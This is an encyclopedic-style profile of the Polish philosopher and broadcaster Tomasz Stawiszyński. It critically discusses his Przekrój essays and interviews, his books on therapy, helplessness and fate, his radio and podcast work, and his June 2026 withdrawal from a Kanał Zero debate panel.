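# Tomasz Stawiszyński: Polish philosopher, essayist and broadcaster

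## Education, journalism and the Przekrój essays

Tomasz Stawiszyński (born 1978) is a Polish philosopher, essayist and broadcaster. He hosts programmes about philosophy on TOK FM, a Polish talk radio station, writes a column for *Tygodnik Powszechny*, a Catholic weekly from Kraków, and created the podcast *Skądinąd* ("From Elsewhere" or "By the Way"). His book *Skirmishes with Freud* (2013) is about the myths, temptations and traps of psychotherapy, and he has since published several more books. He writes and broadcasts in Polish, so readers abroad have had little chance to come across him except through his work for *Przekrój* (roughly "p-SHEH-crooy"), a Polish magazine of culture and ideas with an English edition. Przekrój's *Tomasz Stawiszyński* dates his time as an editor of its Society section to 2016–2020 and lists a dozen of his essays and interviews in English.

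His education is harder to establish. Literary Bibliography's *Tomasz Stawiszyński* lists him as a philosopher and opinion journalist, and the biographical notes in Aspen Institute's *Tomasz Stawiszyński* and Conrad Festival's *Tomasz Stawiszyński* also begin by calling him a philosopher. None of these names a university, a degree or a graduation year, so "philosopher" may refer to a qualification or simply to his work. They give almost as little detail about his early press career. An older Aspen Institute note, which lists *Skirmishes with Freud* as his only book, describes him as a columnist and radio author but names no newspaper or magazine. His post at *Przekrój* is the first press job these biographies date.

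### The essays

Przekrój (2018) invited English readers to take a break from the fast pace of daily news, and Stawiszyński's essays fit that aim. They tend to start with something popular and look for an older or less obvious source. In *Possessed by Possession* he discusses the revival of exorcism since the 1970s in films, books and actual practice. In *Be Water* he traces Bruce Lee's philosophy mainly to Western sources, above all the American counterculture, rather than Chinese ones. He also reads John Rambo alongside Heraclitus, the early Greek thinker who held that gods live everywhere, including in things people find repugnant.

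"Escape to the Apocalypse" applies the same approach to the Western appetite for catastrophe. Abrahamic eschatology, the teaching about last things in Judaism, Christianity and Islam, holds that the world is heading for an end. Przekrój suggests in introducing the essay that this may be why catastrophe so captivates the West. Many people who enjoy films about the end of the world no longer expect a Last Judgement, so the explanation works only if the expectation of an end can outlast the religious belief. It also has to account for destruction in other traditions, since the Norse gods fall at Ragnarök and worlds dissolve and begin again in Hindu cosmology. The Abrahamic inheritance therefore probably explains the form of the Western fantasy (a single, final ending with a verdict) better than it explains the fascination itself. A history of the mood also cannot settle whether a particular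 warning is true, since someone may fear nuclear war because of scripture or because of the number of warheads.

The essay's title describes people escaping *to* the apocalypse, as if the end of the world were a refuge. In "You Must Change Your Life", Stawiszyński discusses the many people who seek refuge from uncertain times by working on themselves, hoping to adapt as circumstances shift. He considers two writers who might help them. The Canadian psychologist Jordan Peterson became famous with a book of rules for living, in which he tells readers to put their own house in order before they criticise the world. The other is the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. The essay shares its title with one of his books, and the phrase was originally a line in a poem by Rainer Maria Rilke.

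Sloterdijk offers a theory of why people want rules like the ones Peterson gives. In *You must change your life*, he argues against the idea that religion is returning and describes humans as creatures that make themselves through exercises. The Aspen Institute's *Culture as a Source of Practice* sets out the argument in more detail. Sloterdijk holds that there have never been religions as such, only systems of training that people mistook for religions. His main example is Scientology, because the story of its founding and its series of initiations show the training system clearly. He defines practice as any activity that maintains or improves a person's ability to repeat it, whether or not the person thinks of it as practice. The definition covers prayer, fasting and an hour on a treadmill at a modern gym, which he sees as a remnant of asceticism without the hope of transcendence.

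Sloterdijk also argues that human beings have three immune systems: a biological one that fights microbes, a social one consisting of law, mutual aid and armed defence, and a symbolic one with which people brace themselves in imagination against fate and death. On this view, a person who takes up a regime of self-improvement in a bad year is mounting an immune response, which closely fits Stawiszyński's starting point. The theory's weakness is that its definition covers monks, bodybuilders and Scientologists but gives no help in choosing between them. A reader who wants to know *which* change to make has to look elsewhere, for example to Peterson. The theory is also open to the political objection that people who adapt to their circumstances leave those circumstances unchanged.

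"Say Yes to the World" discusses Friedrich Nietzsche's best-known sentence, "God is dead". Stawiszyński reads it as an invitation to affirm one's life, whereas it is usually read as a provocative attack on religion. Nietzsche's text supports him well. In *The Gay Science* (1882), a madman brings the news to a marketplace. The people who laugh at him there are already unbelievers, and he complains that they have not grasped what they have lost. Later in the book, Nietzsche resolves to become someone who only says yes, and asks whether the reader could bear to live the same life again endlessly, in every detail. With no divine plan to justify a life from outside, a person has to be able to want it as it is, including its pain. Stawiszyński's reading fits the sentence better than it fits Nietzsche himself, who went on to write *The Antichrist*, an unmistakable attack on Christianity.

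### The interviews

Stawiszyński's interviews open with a story about himself, often a slightly humiliating one, in which he usually experiences something his guest studies. Before flying to Tel Aviv to meet Carlo Strenger, who wrote that modern culture denies mortality, he gets no reply to his messages and starts to wonder whether Strenger has died. In *Sadness Is Not a Disease*, Stawiszyński travels to Princeton to meet Allan Horwitz, an American sociologist of mental illness. A New York hotel has cancelled his room, a ventilator outside the room he finds instead keeps him awake, and he reaches Horwitz's porch after 36 hours without sleep, suspecting that he looks like an eccentric. He then asks Horwitz whether he considers himself a normal person.

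The joke leads straight to the argument. Horwitz replies that he is absolutely not normal, then corrects himself by separating two senses of the word. He is not normal in the statistical sense of "typical", but he is in the sense of "not disordered". Stawiszyński asks what "disordered" means, and Horwitz answers that the clear cases involve a dysfunction in a natural apparatus, such as perception, motivation, cognition or emotion. A broad fuzzy area lies between clear disorder and clear normality, and he concedes that most cases probably don't fit either end completely.

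Horwitz became known for a thesis that rests on this distinction. In *The Loss of Sadness*, he and Wakefield accept that depressive disorder exists and can be devastating. They argue that its apparent epidemic reflects a change in classification, and that psychiatry has come to treat much ordinary sadness as abnormal since 1980, when the American profession published the third edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM. If disorder means a broken apparatus, grief after a loss is not a disorder, because the apparatus is working as it should. A checklist of symptoms cannot tell the two apart. Borderline cases are difficult because a doctor whose patient has slept badly for a month after a divorce cannot inspect the apparatus, and refusing a diagnosis may deny that patient useful treatment. Stawiszyński is hardly a neutral questioner on this point, since he calls Horwitz one of his intellectual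 idols and writes that he devoured his books.

In *Emotional Illusions*, his interview with Eva Illouz, an Israeli sociologist who studies love under capitalism, Stawiszyński describes walking through Paris in spring among couples holding hands. He notices how well the city is equipped for them, with bars, snug hotels and quiet alleys, none of it cheap, and wonders whether love or the infrastructure came first. The intuitive answer is love, but he presents Illouz as holding the opposite. His first question sets out the common view that emotions are private, sit inside the head and belong to psychology or neuroscience, then asks about her claim that they are social.

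Illouz finds this almost too obvious to discuss, like telling a biologist that bodies consist of cells. People express feelings in language, and language is a social institution. But she then complicates his account. She argues that people are mostly in "emotional zones" where several feelings mix, and that language pushes them to pick one word. Anger, for example, often has unacknowledged shame underneath it. If the word doesn't fully match the experience, part of the experience escapes social construction. This is a more modest position than the one in his introduction, where he comes close to presenting love as a product of Parisian capitalism.

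Stawiszyński likes the bold version of an idea. In his introduction to *A Cure for a Lack of Reason*, he declares that nothing is more invigorating than a well-argued idea that offends common sense, and describes the history of philosophy as a conga line of outsiders and eccentrics. He includes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who wrote *Against Empathy*, among them. In Stawiszyński's summary, Bloom argues that feeling what others feel favours family, tribe and people like oneself, and so can turn outsiders into enemies. Bloom concludes that a liberal democracy should cultivate rational compassion and curb empathy. Stawiszyński adds that, according to Bloom, nothing good comes of empathy. Bloom's position in the book is milder, since he grants empathy a place in friendship and in the pleasure of fiction and denies only that it makes a good moral guide.

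His longest run of objections comes in *Rage and the Polish Question*, a conversation with Martha Nussbaum, the American philosopher of emotion and politics. They met in Chicago in October 2016, during the protests in Poland against a stricter abortion law. Nussbaum distrusts anger, so Stawiszyński begins with an apparent counterexample, in which furious Polish women went into the streets and the most restrictive bill failed. She questions that description because anger, as she defines it, includes a wish to retaliate, and she saw no sign that the protesters wanted to hurt anybody. She calls what they felt "transitional anger", in which people protest an outrage and look ahead to preventing the next one.

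Stawiszyński then asks the harder question of how people can compromise when one side believes it possesses eternal truth. Nussbaum draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that because citizens hold many reasonable views of the good life, political principles must be limited enough for all of them to share, and everyone owes the others respect. When Stawiszyński asks what happens if this is not the case, she points to the gay rights movement, which won people over peacefully, with television comedies among its best tools. He objects that for Catholics abortion is murder, and no one treats murder as a matter of viewpoint. This objection shows that her theory is incomplete. She admits that the comparison with gay rights fails, because nobody thinks that a consensual act kills someone, and that this makes abortion "uniquely inflammatory". She still rejects the Catholic position,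 and proposes that both sides start by helping children who are already born and hungry.

Stawiszyński's worry about the fragility of liberal institutions has held up better than Nussbaum's reassurance. He told her that protests by the European Union, the Venice Commission (which advises European states on constitutional law) and lawyers' associations had had no effect on the Polish government, and he also mentioned Donald Trump. Nussbaum agreed that liberal democracy is always fragile, but the month before Trump won the election, she thought his victory looked increasingly impossible.

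In the second half of the conversation, Stawiszyński begins to use his questions to argue a thesis of his own. Drawing on the historian Christopher Lasch, he suggests that modern culture worships fitness, youth and productivity, represses weakness, and relies on antidepressants as a result. This conflicts somewhat with an essay that offers self-improvement as a help in uncertain times. Nussbaum does not accept his thesis. She likes carrying her own suitcase, and she thinks compulsory retirement does more harm than ambition. When he objects, citing Freud, that suppressed anger returns in other forms, such as depression, she rejects the picture of emotions as a fluid under pressure. She thinks emotions contain judgements, and that people can learn to drop the foolish ones.

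He then argues that the culture fears grief, citing as evidence that the latest DSM has cut normal grief to two weeks. This oversimplifies the change. Under the fourth edition, clinicians generally did not diagnose major depression in the first two months after a death. The fifth edition, published in 2013, dropped that exception, so mourners can now be diagnosed under the usual criteria, which require at least five symptoms lasting two weeks. Sadness alone is not enough. Nussbaum agrees that there is a problem, but adds that people can also grieve too much over the wrong things, such as their lost looks. He moves on to death and Plato's idea that philosophy is a preparation for it. She dislikes the idea because Plato meant separating oneself from the body, and she would happily live to 200. When he asks whether she is afraid of death, she answers "Of course" and recommends not brooding on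 it.

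## The books: psychotherapy, catastrophe, helplessness and fate

Stawiszyński had already published *Skirmishes with Freud* (2013), on what can go wrong in the treatment of unhappy people, when he asked Allan Horwitz about the diagnosis of sadness. Sigmund Freud developed psychoanalysis in Vienna from the 1890s. In his theory, wishes and memories that people keep out of awareness, many of them from childhood, still shape their behaviour and return as symptoms, dreams and slips of the tongue. In treatment, the patient says whatever comes to mind and the analyst interprets it, because recognising the conflict behind a symptom is supposed to ease it.

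Anyone who skirmishes with Freud has to decide which version of psychoanalysis to criticise. In *Odmiany psychoanalizy* ("Varieties of Psychoanalysis"), Duda and Sobolewska (2022) describe psychoanalysis as a field of many voices and consider its readiness to change one of its merits. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this elasticity was its main defect. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. He argued that a Freudian could explain the murderer by repression and the rescuer by sublimation, so nothing anybody did could count against the theory. Sciences also change their doctrines, so Popper's complaint is serious only if analysts changed theirs without evidence forcing them to.

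The book's subject, psychotherapy, also extends well beyond Freud. It now includes cognitive behavioural therapy, which trains patients to notice and test the thoughts that keep them anxious or low. Researchers have compared this therapy with other treatments in hundreds of trials, and refuting the Oedipus complex does not undermine the therapy or that research.

Stawiszyński seems to object to bad practice more than to therapy itself. In an endorsement for a book by the psychologist Tomasz Witkowski, he praises him for tracking down abuses in therapy and for giving a voice to both the victims and eminent psychotherapists, with whom Witkowski discusses each case. Stawiszyński writes that anyone who wants to practise psychotherapy honestly, or to undergo it, has to face what the book describes. Although an endorsement is advertising, this one commits him to the view that honest practice is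 possible. The promotional text printed after it is harsher and raises the possibility that therapy is a tool for hurting people who are already hurt. Witkowski told Stack (2017), in *Q&A*, that he had worked at two Polish and two German universities, but began writing popular psychology books because he did not want to spend his life "scrambling up the academic career ladder".

Case histories of this kind can prove that therapy sometimes harms people, but not how often. In a survey of more than 14,000 patients in England and Wales, published by Mike Crawford and colleagues in 2016, about one in twenty reported lasting bad effects. In most trials, patients who have therapy do better on average than those who don't. These findings favour starting therapy aware of the risks over avoiding it, which is roughly what the endorsement recommends.

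### Escape from Helplessness

The Aspen Institute and the Conrad Festival both list *What to Do Before the End of the World* next among his books. The title turns the theme of "Escape to the Apocalypse" into a practical question, and the answer depends a good deal on whether the end is one person's death or everyone's. Nobody can prevent their own death, and philosophers have long advised people to live with it in mind. But people can try to stop a nuclear war, so accepting the prospect as calmly as one's own death would mean giving up too early.

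*Escape from Helplessness* followed in 2021. The festival calls it and the two earlier books best-sellers but gives no figures. Znak's *Rights Catalogue Spring 2025* lists it under the imprint Znak Literanova. Its Polish title, *Ucieczka od bezradności*, recalls that of the Polish edition of Erich Fromm's *Escape from Freedom* (1941). Fromm, a psychoanalyst, argued that people who cannot bear the isolation of modern freedom turn to authoritarian leaders. Stawiszyński writes about people who avoid facing the fact that much of what happens to them is beyond their power.

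The essays range widely. Boni (2021) reviewed them in *Ucieczka od bezradności* for the Polish magazine *Książki* ("Books"), and the library record of her review lists death, sadness, violence and responsibility as subjects, as well as helplessness. Another review, *Ucieczka od bezradności* (2022), by a blogger who had never been much drawn to philosophy, goes through the arguments one by one. By the blogger's account, Stawiszyński attacks a cult of permanent happiness and optimism on which he thinks late capitalism rests. Nobody is happy all the time, so he wants to restore the balance between the bright and dark sides of life. A commenter under the review usefully corrects this, saying that happiness and optimism do no harm in themselves and that the trouble starts when people expect happiness to be eternal and optimism to be everywhere.

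He develops the point through the example of mourning. Communities used to mark a death together, and mourning could last for months or longer. Grief was an ordinary part of life, and other people helped the bereaved to recover. The French historian Philippe Ariès gave a similar account in the 1970s, and the sociologist Norbert Elias accused him of romanticising a past in which many people died in pain and terror. The same objection applies to Stawiszyński, but it weakens his argument only a little, because he needs to claim only that neighbours once shared the work of mourning. That can be true even if nobody would want to return to life in those villages.

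He then makes the riskier claim that people respond to loss in their own ways, and that mourning for two weeks and mourning for a lifetime are both normal. Psychiatrists have since moved in the opposite direction. In 2022 the American diagnostic manual added prolonged grief disorder, which clinicians can diagnose when an adult still longs intensely for the dead person, and has several other symptoms, at least a year after the death. In a 2005 trial by Katherine Shear and colleagues, about half of the patients responded to a therapy for persistent grief, compared with 28 per cent of those who had a standard therapy. Someone who has grieved for ten years and would like to stop gains little from being told that their grief is normal.

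Stawiszyński accepts that depressed people suffer, but he suspects that some depression is grief that a person never properly lived through. He also thinks that too many people rely on therapy and antidepressants for trivial troubles. His view is close to that of Horwitz and Wakefield, who blame the diagnostic manual for turning sadness into illness. The blogger points to broader causes, namely individualism, consumerism, the pace of life and weakening ties between people.

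The idea that unfinished grief returns as depression is close to psychoanalysis. Freud compared the two states in "Mourning and Melancholia" (1917), and Stawiszyński had cited him to Martha Nussbaum for a similar claim about suppressed anger. Although he wrote *Skirmishes with Freud*, Stawiszyński evidently still accepts a fair amount of Freud's thinking. Research on bereavement gives this idea about grief little support. George Bonanno and colleagues studied older married people in the United States who had been interviewed years before some of them were widowed, and followed the widowed for 18 months after the death. Nearly half showed little depression at any point, and hardly any broke down late, though more should have if unexpressed grief builds up. The idea is also hard to reconcile with Stawiszyński's own claim that every way of mourning is normal, because it is then hard to see how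 anyone could fail to grieve properly.

He has a better case on medication. When Jay Fournier and colleagues pooled data from several trials in 2010, antidepressants worked clearly better than placebo in people with very severe depression, but barely better in people with mild or moderate symptoms. But untreated illness is also common. In the World Health Organization's surveys of 21 countries, only about one in six people with depression received even minimally adequate treatment. A country can overtreat the mildly unhappy while neglecting the ill, and an essay that warns readers against leaning on treatment will reach both groups.

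He moves from grief to events that overwhelm the mind. He argues that people normally look for the most straightforward explanation, but when something unthinkable happens, that explanation seems incredible and conspiracy theories spring up. He applies this to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Covid-19 pandemic and the Smolensk air crash. The crash fits his argument well. In April 2010 the Polish president, Lech Kaczyński, and 95 other people died when their plane came down in fog in western Russia. Polish investigators concluded that the crew had descended too low in bad visibility. Leading politicians in Kaczyński's party, Law and Justice, went on claiming for years that explosions had destroyed the plane, and an assassination would at least be a cause on the same scale as the loss.

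The pandemic fits less well. The blogger describes it as beyond anyone's imagination until it happened, but the commenter points out that people in Asia already knew SARS. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an international panel, warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic.

If helplessness drives such theories, people who feel powerless should be quicker to believe them. In 2008 Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky reported that when they made volunteers feel that they lacked control, those volunteers saw more images in random dots and suspected more conspiracies. Ten years later Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder ran a series of similar experiments and found that a loss of control did not make people see more patterns. The explanation is still plausible for Smolensk, but the laboratory evidence for it is weak.

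In another essay, on what the blogger calls "noble violence", Stawiszyński argues that people are reluctant to do evil and therefore invent absurd excuses for it, usually that it is the lesser of two evils. The blogger's example is Russia's claim that it invaded Ukraine to free the inhabitants from a fascist government. This example can hardly come from the book, which appeared the year before the full-scale invasion. But the Ukrainians who shot back also justified their violence as the lesser evil, and they were right, so suspicion of such justifications is healthy but not enough to tell which ones are excuses.

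Alan Fiske and Tage Rai argued in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most people who commit violence sincerely believe it is right, or even a duty. If so, their moral reasons come before the act, and exposing those reasons as excuses will not stop anyone.

The last chapter gives the book its title. Stawiszyński argues that helplessness is an indispensable part of life, but that contemporary culture looks for a solution to every kind of misery, including some that people should accept. He ends by calling for the return of the dark side of existence and for the strength to face what is unpleasant but inevitable.

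The chapter's argument depends on what counts as "inevitable". Surgeons thought pain during operations was inevitable until they began using ether in 1846, and patients benefited because somebody refused to accept it. The chapter is also in tension with the attack on late capitalism, since accepting misery, like Sloterdijk's exercises, can leave its social causes unchanged. Stawiszyński could answer that people have to admit they are suffering before they can change the cause, and that compulsory optimism prevents them from admitting it. That would be a good answer, but it makes acceptance the first step towards a remedy.

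### Rules and fate

*Rules for a Time of Chaos*, also from Znak Literanova, came between *Escape from Helplessness* and the 2024 book. Its title shares the words "rules" and "chaos" with Jordan Peterson's *12 Rules for Life: An Antidote to Chaos* (2018), and Stawiszyński had already examined Peterson in "You Must Change Your Life". Peterson promises an antidote to chaos, while Stawiszyński's title sounds more like advice to people who expect the chaos to continue. The wording of a title is slight evidence for this interpretation, but it would suit Stawiszyński's earlier work in *Escape from Helplessness*.

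Stawiszyński's publisher, Znak, classifies him inconsistently in its catalogue. In the foreword, Znak's president, Dominika Kozłowska, places his essays beside the work of Józef Tischner, a priest and philosopher, and Leszek Kołakowski, the philosopher and historian of Marxism, and says they help readers find their way in the chaos of modernity. The contents list puts Tischner under religion, history, philosophy and social science, but Stawiszyński's three books are under "Health, Food, Wellbeing and Art", between a volume of conversations about coming out of a mental crisis and a guide to the cuisine of Lviv. That category is an odd fit for an attack on the cult of happiness, though it may reach the readers who most need one.

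*The Return of Fate* followed from the same imprint on 13 November 2024. According to the online shop zakupywgodzine.pl, Stawiszyński considers in the 352-page book whether people are masters of their own destiny or subject to higher powers. The shop says he takes on the worldviews of rationalism, Christianity and esotericism, and wonders whether fate is bound to return now that science and religion no longer give satisfactory answers.

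This question is harder than a sales description can show, because fate is more than a lack of control. The Latin *fatum* originally meant something spoken, a decree. A person who falls ill by chance is merely unlucky, but a fated illness gives them a place in some larger order, even a cruel one. The return of fate might mean that people are finally admitting how little they control. It might equally be another escape, since fate, like a conspiracy, is an explanation in which nothing happens by accident.

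Ancient critics of fatalism argued that if a patient's recovery is fated, calling a doctor makes no difference. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that the recovery and the call may be fated together, so that the patient recovers because the doctor comes. On his view, people who believe in fate still have good reason to call a doctor. A writer who asks readers to accept the inevitable needs a reply like this, because otherwise his advice implies that they should do nothing.

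Polskie Radio, the Polish public broadcaster, has also featured Stawiszyński talking about two books, *Ćwiczenia z dysonansu* ("Exercises in Dissonance") and *Rozważania niepoważne* ("Unserious Reflections"). Its notice doesn't list an author for either, and broadcasters often talk about other people's books, so the notice is not enough to show that he wrote them.

### How far one thesis covers the books

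These books may share the idea that modern culture promises people more control over their lives than they can have. *Escape from Helplessness* comes close to stating it, and *The Return of Fate* starts from the same doubt about control, according to the shop's description. The idea also explains why a critic of therapy would become a critic of optimism.

Stawiszyński's target would have to be the later, more optimistic culture of self-improvement rather than Freud. In 1895 Freud told an imagined patient that much would be gained if treatment turned her hysterical misery into "common unhappiness", which is about as modest a promise as Stawiszyński could ask for.

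Several parts of his work do not fit the thesis easily. Training, supervision and complaints procedures can reduce abuse by therapists, so his endorsement of Witkowski amounts to a demand for more control. Rules, even rules for a time of chaos, give people some control over events. The essay on violence fits only indirectly, in that a person who commits an evil to prevent a greater one claims to know what would otherwise happen.

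Mourning is the most awkward case for the thesis about control, although it looks like the best one. The old communities Stawiszyński admires had customs for managing grief, and by his own account these worked, so the bereaved were not helpless. His complaint there is that people now face alone, with a pill or a therapist, what their neighbours once helped them bear. This narrower thesis fits his doubts about therapy and his attack on individualism better than the one about control does. It is much less useful on the subject of fate, which strikes people in close communities as readily as people who live alone.

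## Radio, podcasts and his role in public debate

Stawiszyński spent years making programmes about philosophy for TOK FM, a station that otherwise broadcasts mostly news and political talk. He hosted programmes there until the beginning of May 2026, according to *Kanał Zero z drugim kongresem. Wystąpili m.in. Wiśniewski, Gonciarz i Górski* (2026), an article in the Polish media trade magazine Press. The article gives no reason for his departure.

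According to the older Aspen Institute note, he already had programmes about philosophy on TOK FM when *Skirmishes with Freud* was his only book. His next two books were out by the end of 2021, so he had been on the station for more than four years when he left, and probably much longer. He had also recently launched his own website, according to the same note, where he collects his texts and broadcasts.

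Two of his TOK FM programmes, *Godzina filozofów* ("The Philosophers' Hour") and *Kwadrans filozofa* ("The Philosopher's Quarter of an Hour"), had titles that gave their length. The Conrad Festival translates the second as "Philosopher's Quadrant", confusing *kwadrans*, fifteen minutes, with *kwadrant*, an old instrument for measuring the height of stars. *Filozofów* is plural and *filozofa* singular, so the longer programme may have been a conversation and the shorter one a talk by one person, though the titles alone don't establish this.

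The difference in length matters for philosophy on the radio. A speaker says about 2,000 words in a quarter of an hour, enough to set out one idea and perhaps one objection. In an hour, a guest can answer the objection and the host can raise another. Stawiszyński needed the longer format when he pressed Martha Nussbaum on abortion.

In a short biographical note from autumn 2024, Aspen Institute CE listed only the longer programme among his work for the station. The shorter one may have ended by then, or the note may have omitted it for brevity.

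### The podcasts and the column

Biographies say that Stawiszyński "hosts" his TOK FM programmes but call him the "creator" of the podcast *Skądinąd*, which they list separately from his work for the station. This distinction became more important in May 2026, because a station decides what stays in its schedule, but someone who creates his own podcast can continue it after a radio job ends.

The podcast's title has two English versions because the Polish word *skądinąd* has two uses. It literally means "from elsewhere", as when someone knows something from another source. In ordinary speech it also introduces an aside, much like "by the way". Either sense would suit Stawiszyński's essays in *Przekrój*, where he explains Bruce Lee, for example, through the American counterculture.

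He has made another podcast, *Our Inner Conflicts*, with Cveta Dimitrova. It shares its title with a 1945 book by Karen Horney, a German-born psychoanalyst who broke with Freud over the importance of instinct. Horney thought neurotic people were torn between wanting to please others, to beat them and to get away from them. She also thought Freud too pessimistic, and believed that people could resolve such conflicts and keep growing. If the title is a tribute to her, it is slightly surprising, because Stawiszyński's *Escape from Helplessness* is closer to Freud's promise of "common unhappiness" than to Horney's faith in growth. But he could have borrowed the title without sharing her optimism, and the choice fits a writer who often returns to psychoanalysis despite his disagreements with it.

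His column in the Catholic weekly *Tygodnik Powszechny*, published in Kraków since 1945, reaches a different public. In 1953 its editors refused to print an obituary of Stalin, and the communist authorities took the paper away from them for three years. It published poems and essays by Karol Wojtyła, the future Pope John Paul II, but also work by people who did not share its faith, such as the science fiction writer Stanisław Lem, an atheist. Stawiszyński was still a regular columnist there in autumn 2024, shortly before he published *The Return of Fate*, which challenges the Christian worldview. Some of the weekly's readers must hold the view of abortion that he presented to Nussbaum as the hardest case for liberal compromise.

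### The Kongres Zero withdrawal

Stawiszyński was due to appear on 27 June 2026 at the second Kongres Zero, a ticketed live event held by Kanał Zero ("Channel Zero"). Krzysztof Stanowski, a former sports journalist, launched the popular YouTube channel in 2024. The first congress, in February 2025, sold 4,500 tickets over two days in a Łódź arena with more than 10,000 permanent seats, according to Press. For the second, the organisers booked the Torwar hall in Warsaw, which has 4,806 seats in its stands.

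The programme included a debate titled "Has humanity lost its moral compass?", on how a society's morality affects the fate of the world. According to Do Rzeczy's *"Łamie podstawowe standardy". Terlikowski rezygnuje z udziału w imprezie Stanowskiego* (2026), Marcin Matczak, a law professor, and Tomasz Terlikowski, a conservative commentator who writes mostly about the Catholic Church, were to debate Stawiszyński and Jakub Dymek, a journalist who works with Kanał Zero.

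The trouble began when two tax inspectors ordered a prawn pizza at a family restaurant in Gdańsk and the owner charged them 8 per cent VAT, the rate for an ordinary pizza. According to wPolityce's *Pizza za 2,5 tys. zł. Urzędniczka KAS pisze do Stanowskiego* (2026), the women ate, paid and then showed their official passes. They told the owner that the rate for a pizza with seafood is 23 per cent, and fined the restaurant 2,500 złoty.

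Many people thought the fine absurd. On the programme he presents with Robert Mazurek, Stanowski called the person who had imposed it a stupid, nasty woman. He said she ought to be stripped naked and fastened to a post in a market square, so that everyone could see how stupid an official can be.

On 9 June, Winogrodzki (2026) reported in *Stanowski się zagalopował?* that a trade union activist was among those outraged. The activist Kasia Babis thought the harshness of the attack had to do with the officials' sex. Dominika Długosz, a journalist, pointed out that the inspector had applied the law in force, and asked when Stanowski planned to start burning people at the stake. The tax administration called his words "exceptionally slanderous", as Gazeta.pl reported in *Jest zawiadomienie do prokuratury ws. Stanowskiego*, and its Gdańsk office notified prosecutors of a suspected crime. The finance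 minister, Andrzej Domański, also condemned the remarks.

Stanowski joked about the affair during a live broadcast from a staff party, advising viewers never to insult anyone on the internet, "unless it's nasty women". When a colleague asked to be allowed to insult nasty men as well, he replied that he had a specific case in mind, that he had a reason for calling someone a nasty woman and not a nasty man, and that he was not the one who had carried out an inspection in a certain city. Winogrodzki, who described the party in *Stanowski wrócił do afery z urzędniczką* (2026), adds that Stanowski admitted he was probably in trouble over the affair and joked that he was eating his last meal.

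Terlikowski withdrew on Wednesday 10 June. In a Facebook statement, he objected to violent language with strong sexual undertones, whatever office its target holds. He wrote that people may argue about a law but may not call for violence against the officials who apply it. As a conservative, he also rejected justice in which the media set the public on particular people. These are reasons to condemn Stanowski, but Terlikowski could have raised them with him on stage. He stayed away because he thought nobody could seriously discuss a moral compass at an event whose leader had broken basic moral standards and was not even trying to take his words back.

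Stawiszyński also withdrew from the panel on 11 June. Trela (2026), in *Nagle się wycofał. Trwa seria rezygnacji przed kongresem Zero*, reports that he said he agreed with Terlikowski's statement. The detailed reasons are therefore Terlikowski's and cannot all be attributed to Stawiszyński, least of all the argument about what a conservative can accept.

Stawiszyński and Terlikowski were not obvious allies. They had been booked for opposite sides in Warsaw and had once taken part in a debate on whether a state can be neutral between worldviews. That question is similar to the one about compromise that Stawiszyński asked Nussbaum in 2016. In June 2026 the two men found a principle they shared. The case concerned stripping tax inspectors in public, which few moral traditions would now defend, so their agreement is little evidence of how they would handle a harder issue such as abortion.

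It is debatable whether withdrawing was the best form of protest. A panel on morality was a natural place to raise the matter, in front of people who had paid to attend Stanowski's event and might never read a Facebook post by Terlikowski. Stawiszyński is also good at putting awkward objections to people in person. But the debate was part of what Stanowski was selling tickets for, and a row about him on stage would have made it more entertaining. If he had apologised, staying would have been the better choice. He was still joking about the affair, however, so the two had good reason to think he would treat their criticism as part of the show.

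Stanowski gave his critics a longer answer in a video, which wPolityce reported on 13 June in *Stanowski i urzędniczka KAS. Dziennikarz odpowiada na ataki!* (2026). He said he had never meant tying anybody to a post, and that his critics knew what a metaphor was but dreamed of catching him out. He added that saying they deserved impaling for their hypocrisy would not mean he was sharpening stakes. He said he would not bother to throw a snowball at them and urged others not to either.

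This is a fair answer to anyone who took him literally, and it weakens Terlikowski's charge that he had called for violence, but it does not address the charge of humiliation. An image can degrade a person even if nobody intends to act it out, and Stanowski chose one meant to shame a woman who could hardly reply on equal terms.

Stanowski's other defence was that somebody has to call things by their names, because otherwise politicians would steal everything in the country. Stawiszyński had written in *Escape from Helplessness* about people who excuse the harm they do by pointing to a greater evil, and Terlikowski, in his statement, attacked hatred that people justify with supposedly noble intentions. Stanowski's argument fits both descriptions. He also aimed it at the wrong person, because the inspector had stolen nothing and had not set the VAT rate on prawns.

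The congress went ahead on 27 June despite the protest. A former chief of the army's general staff and a former coach of the national football team discussed managing a crisis, Stanowski and Mazurek debated each other, and charity auctions raised 267,000 złoty for an eight-year-old boy's treatment. The press described the two withdrawals as a protest against Stanowski's insult, but reported no reply from the organisers and did not mention the morality panel among the sessions that took place. Terlikowski had wanted Stanowski to retract his words, but Stanowski defended them in his video.

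The affair also gives some idea of Stawiszyński's standing in Poland a month after he left the radio. The organisers of a show in a large hall wanted him for a debate about morality, and a national weekly reported his refusal. Terlikowski was more prominent in the dispute. He acted first, and journalists quoted his statement at length but gave Stawiszyński's only a sentence or two. Trela introduced Stawiszyński to her readers simply as a philosopher, and Press identified him by the programmes he had just stopped making.
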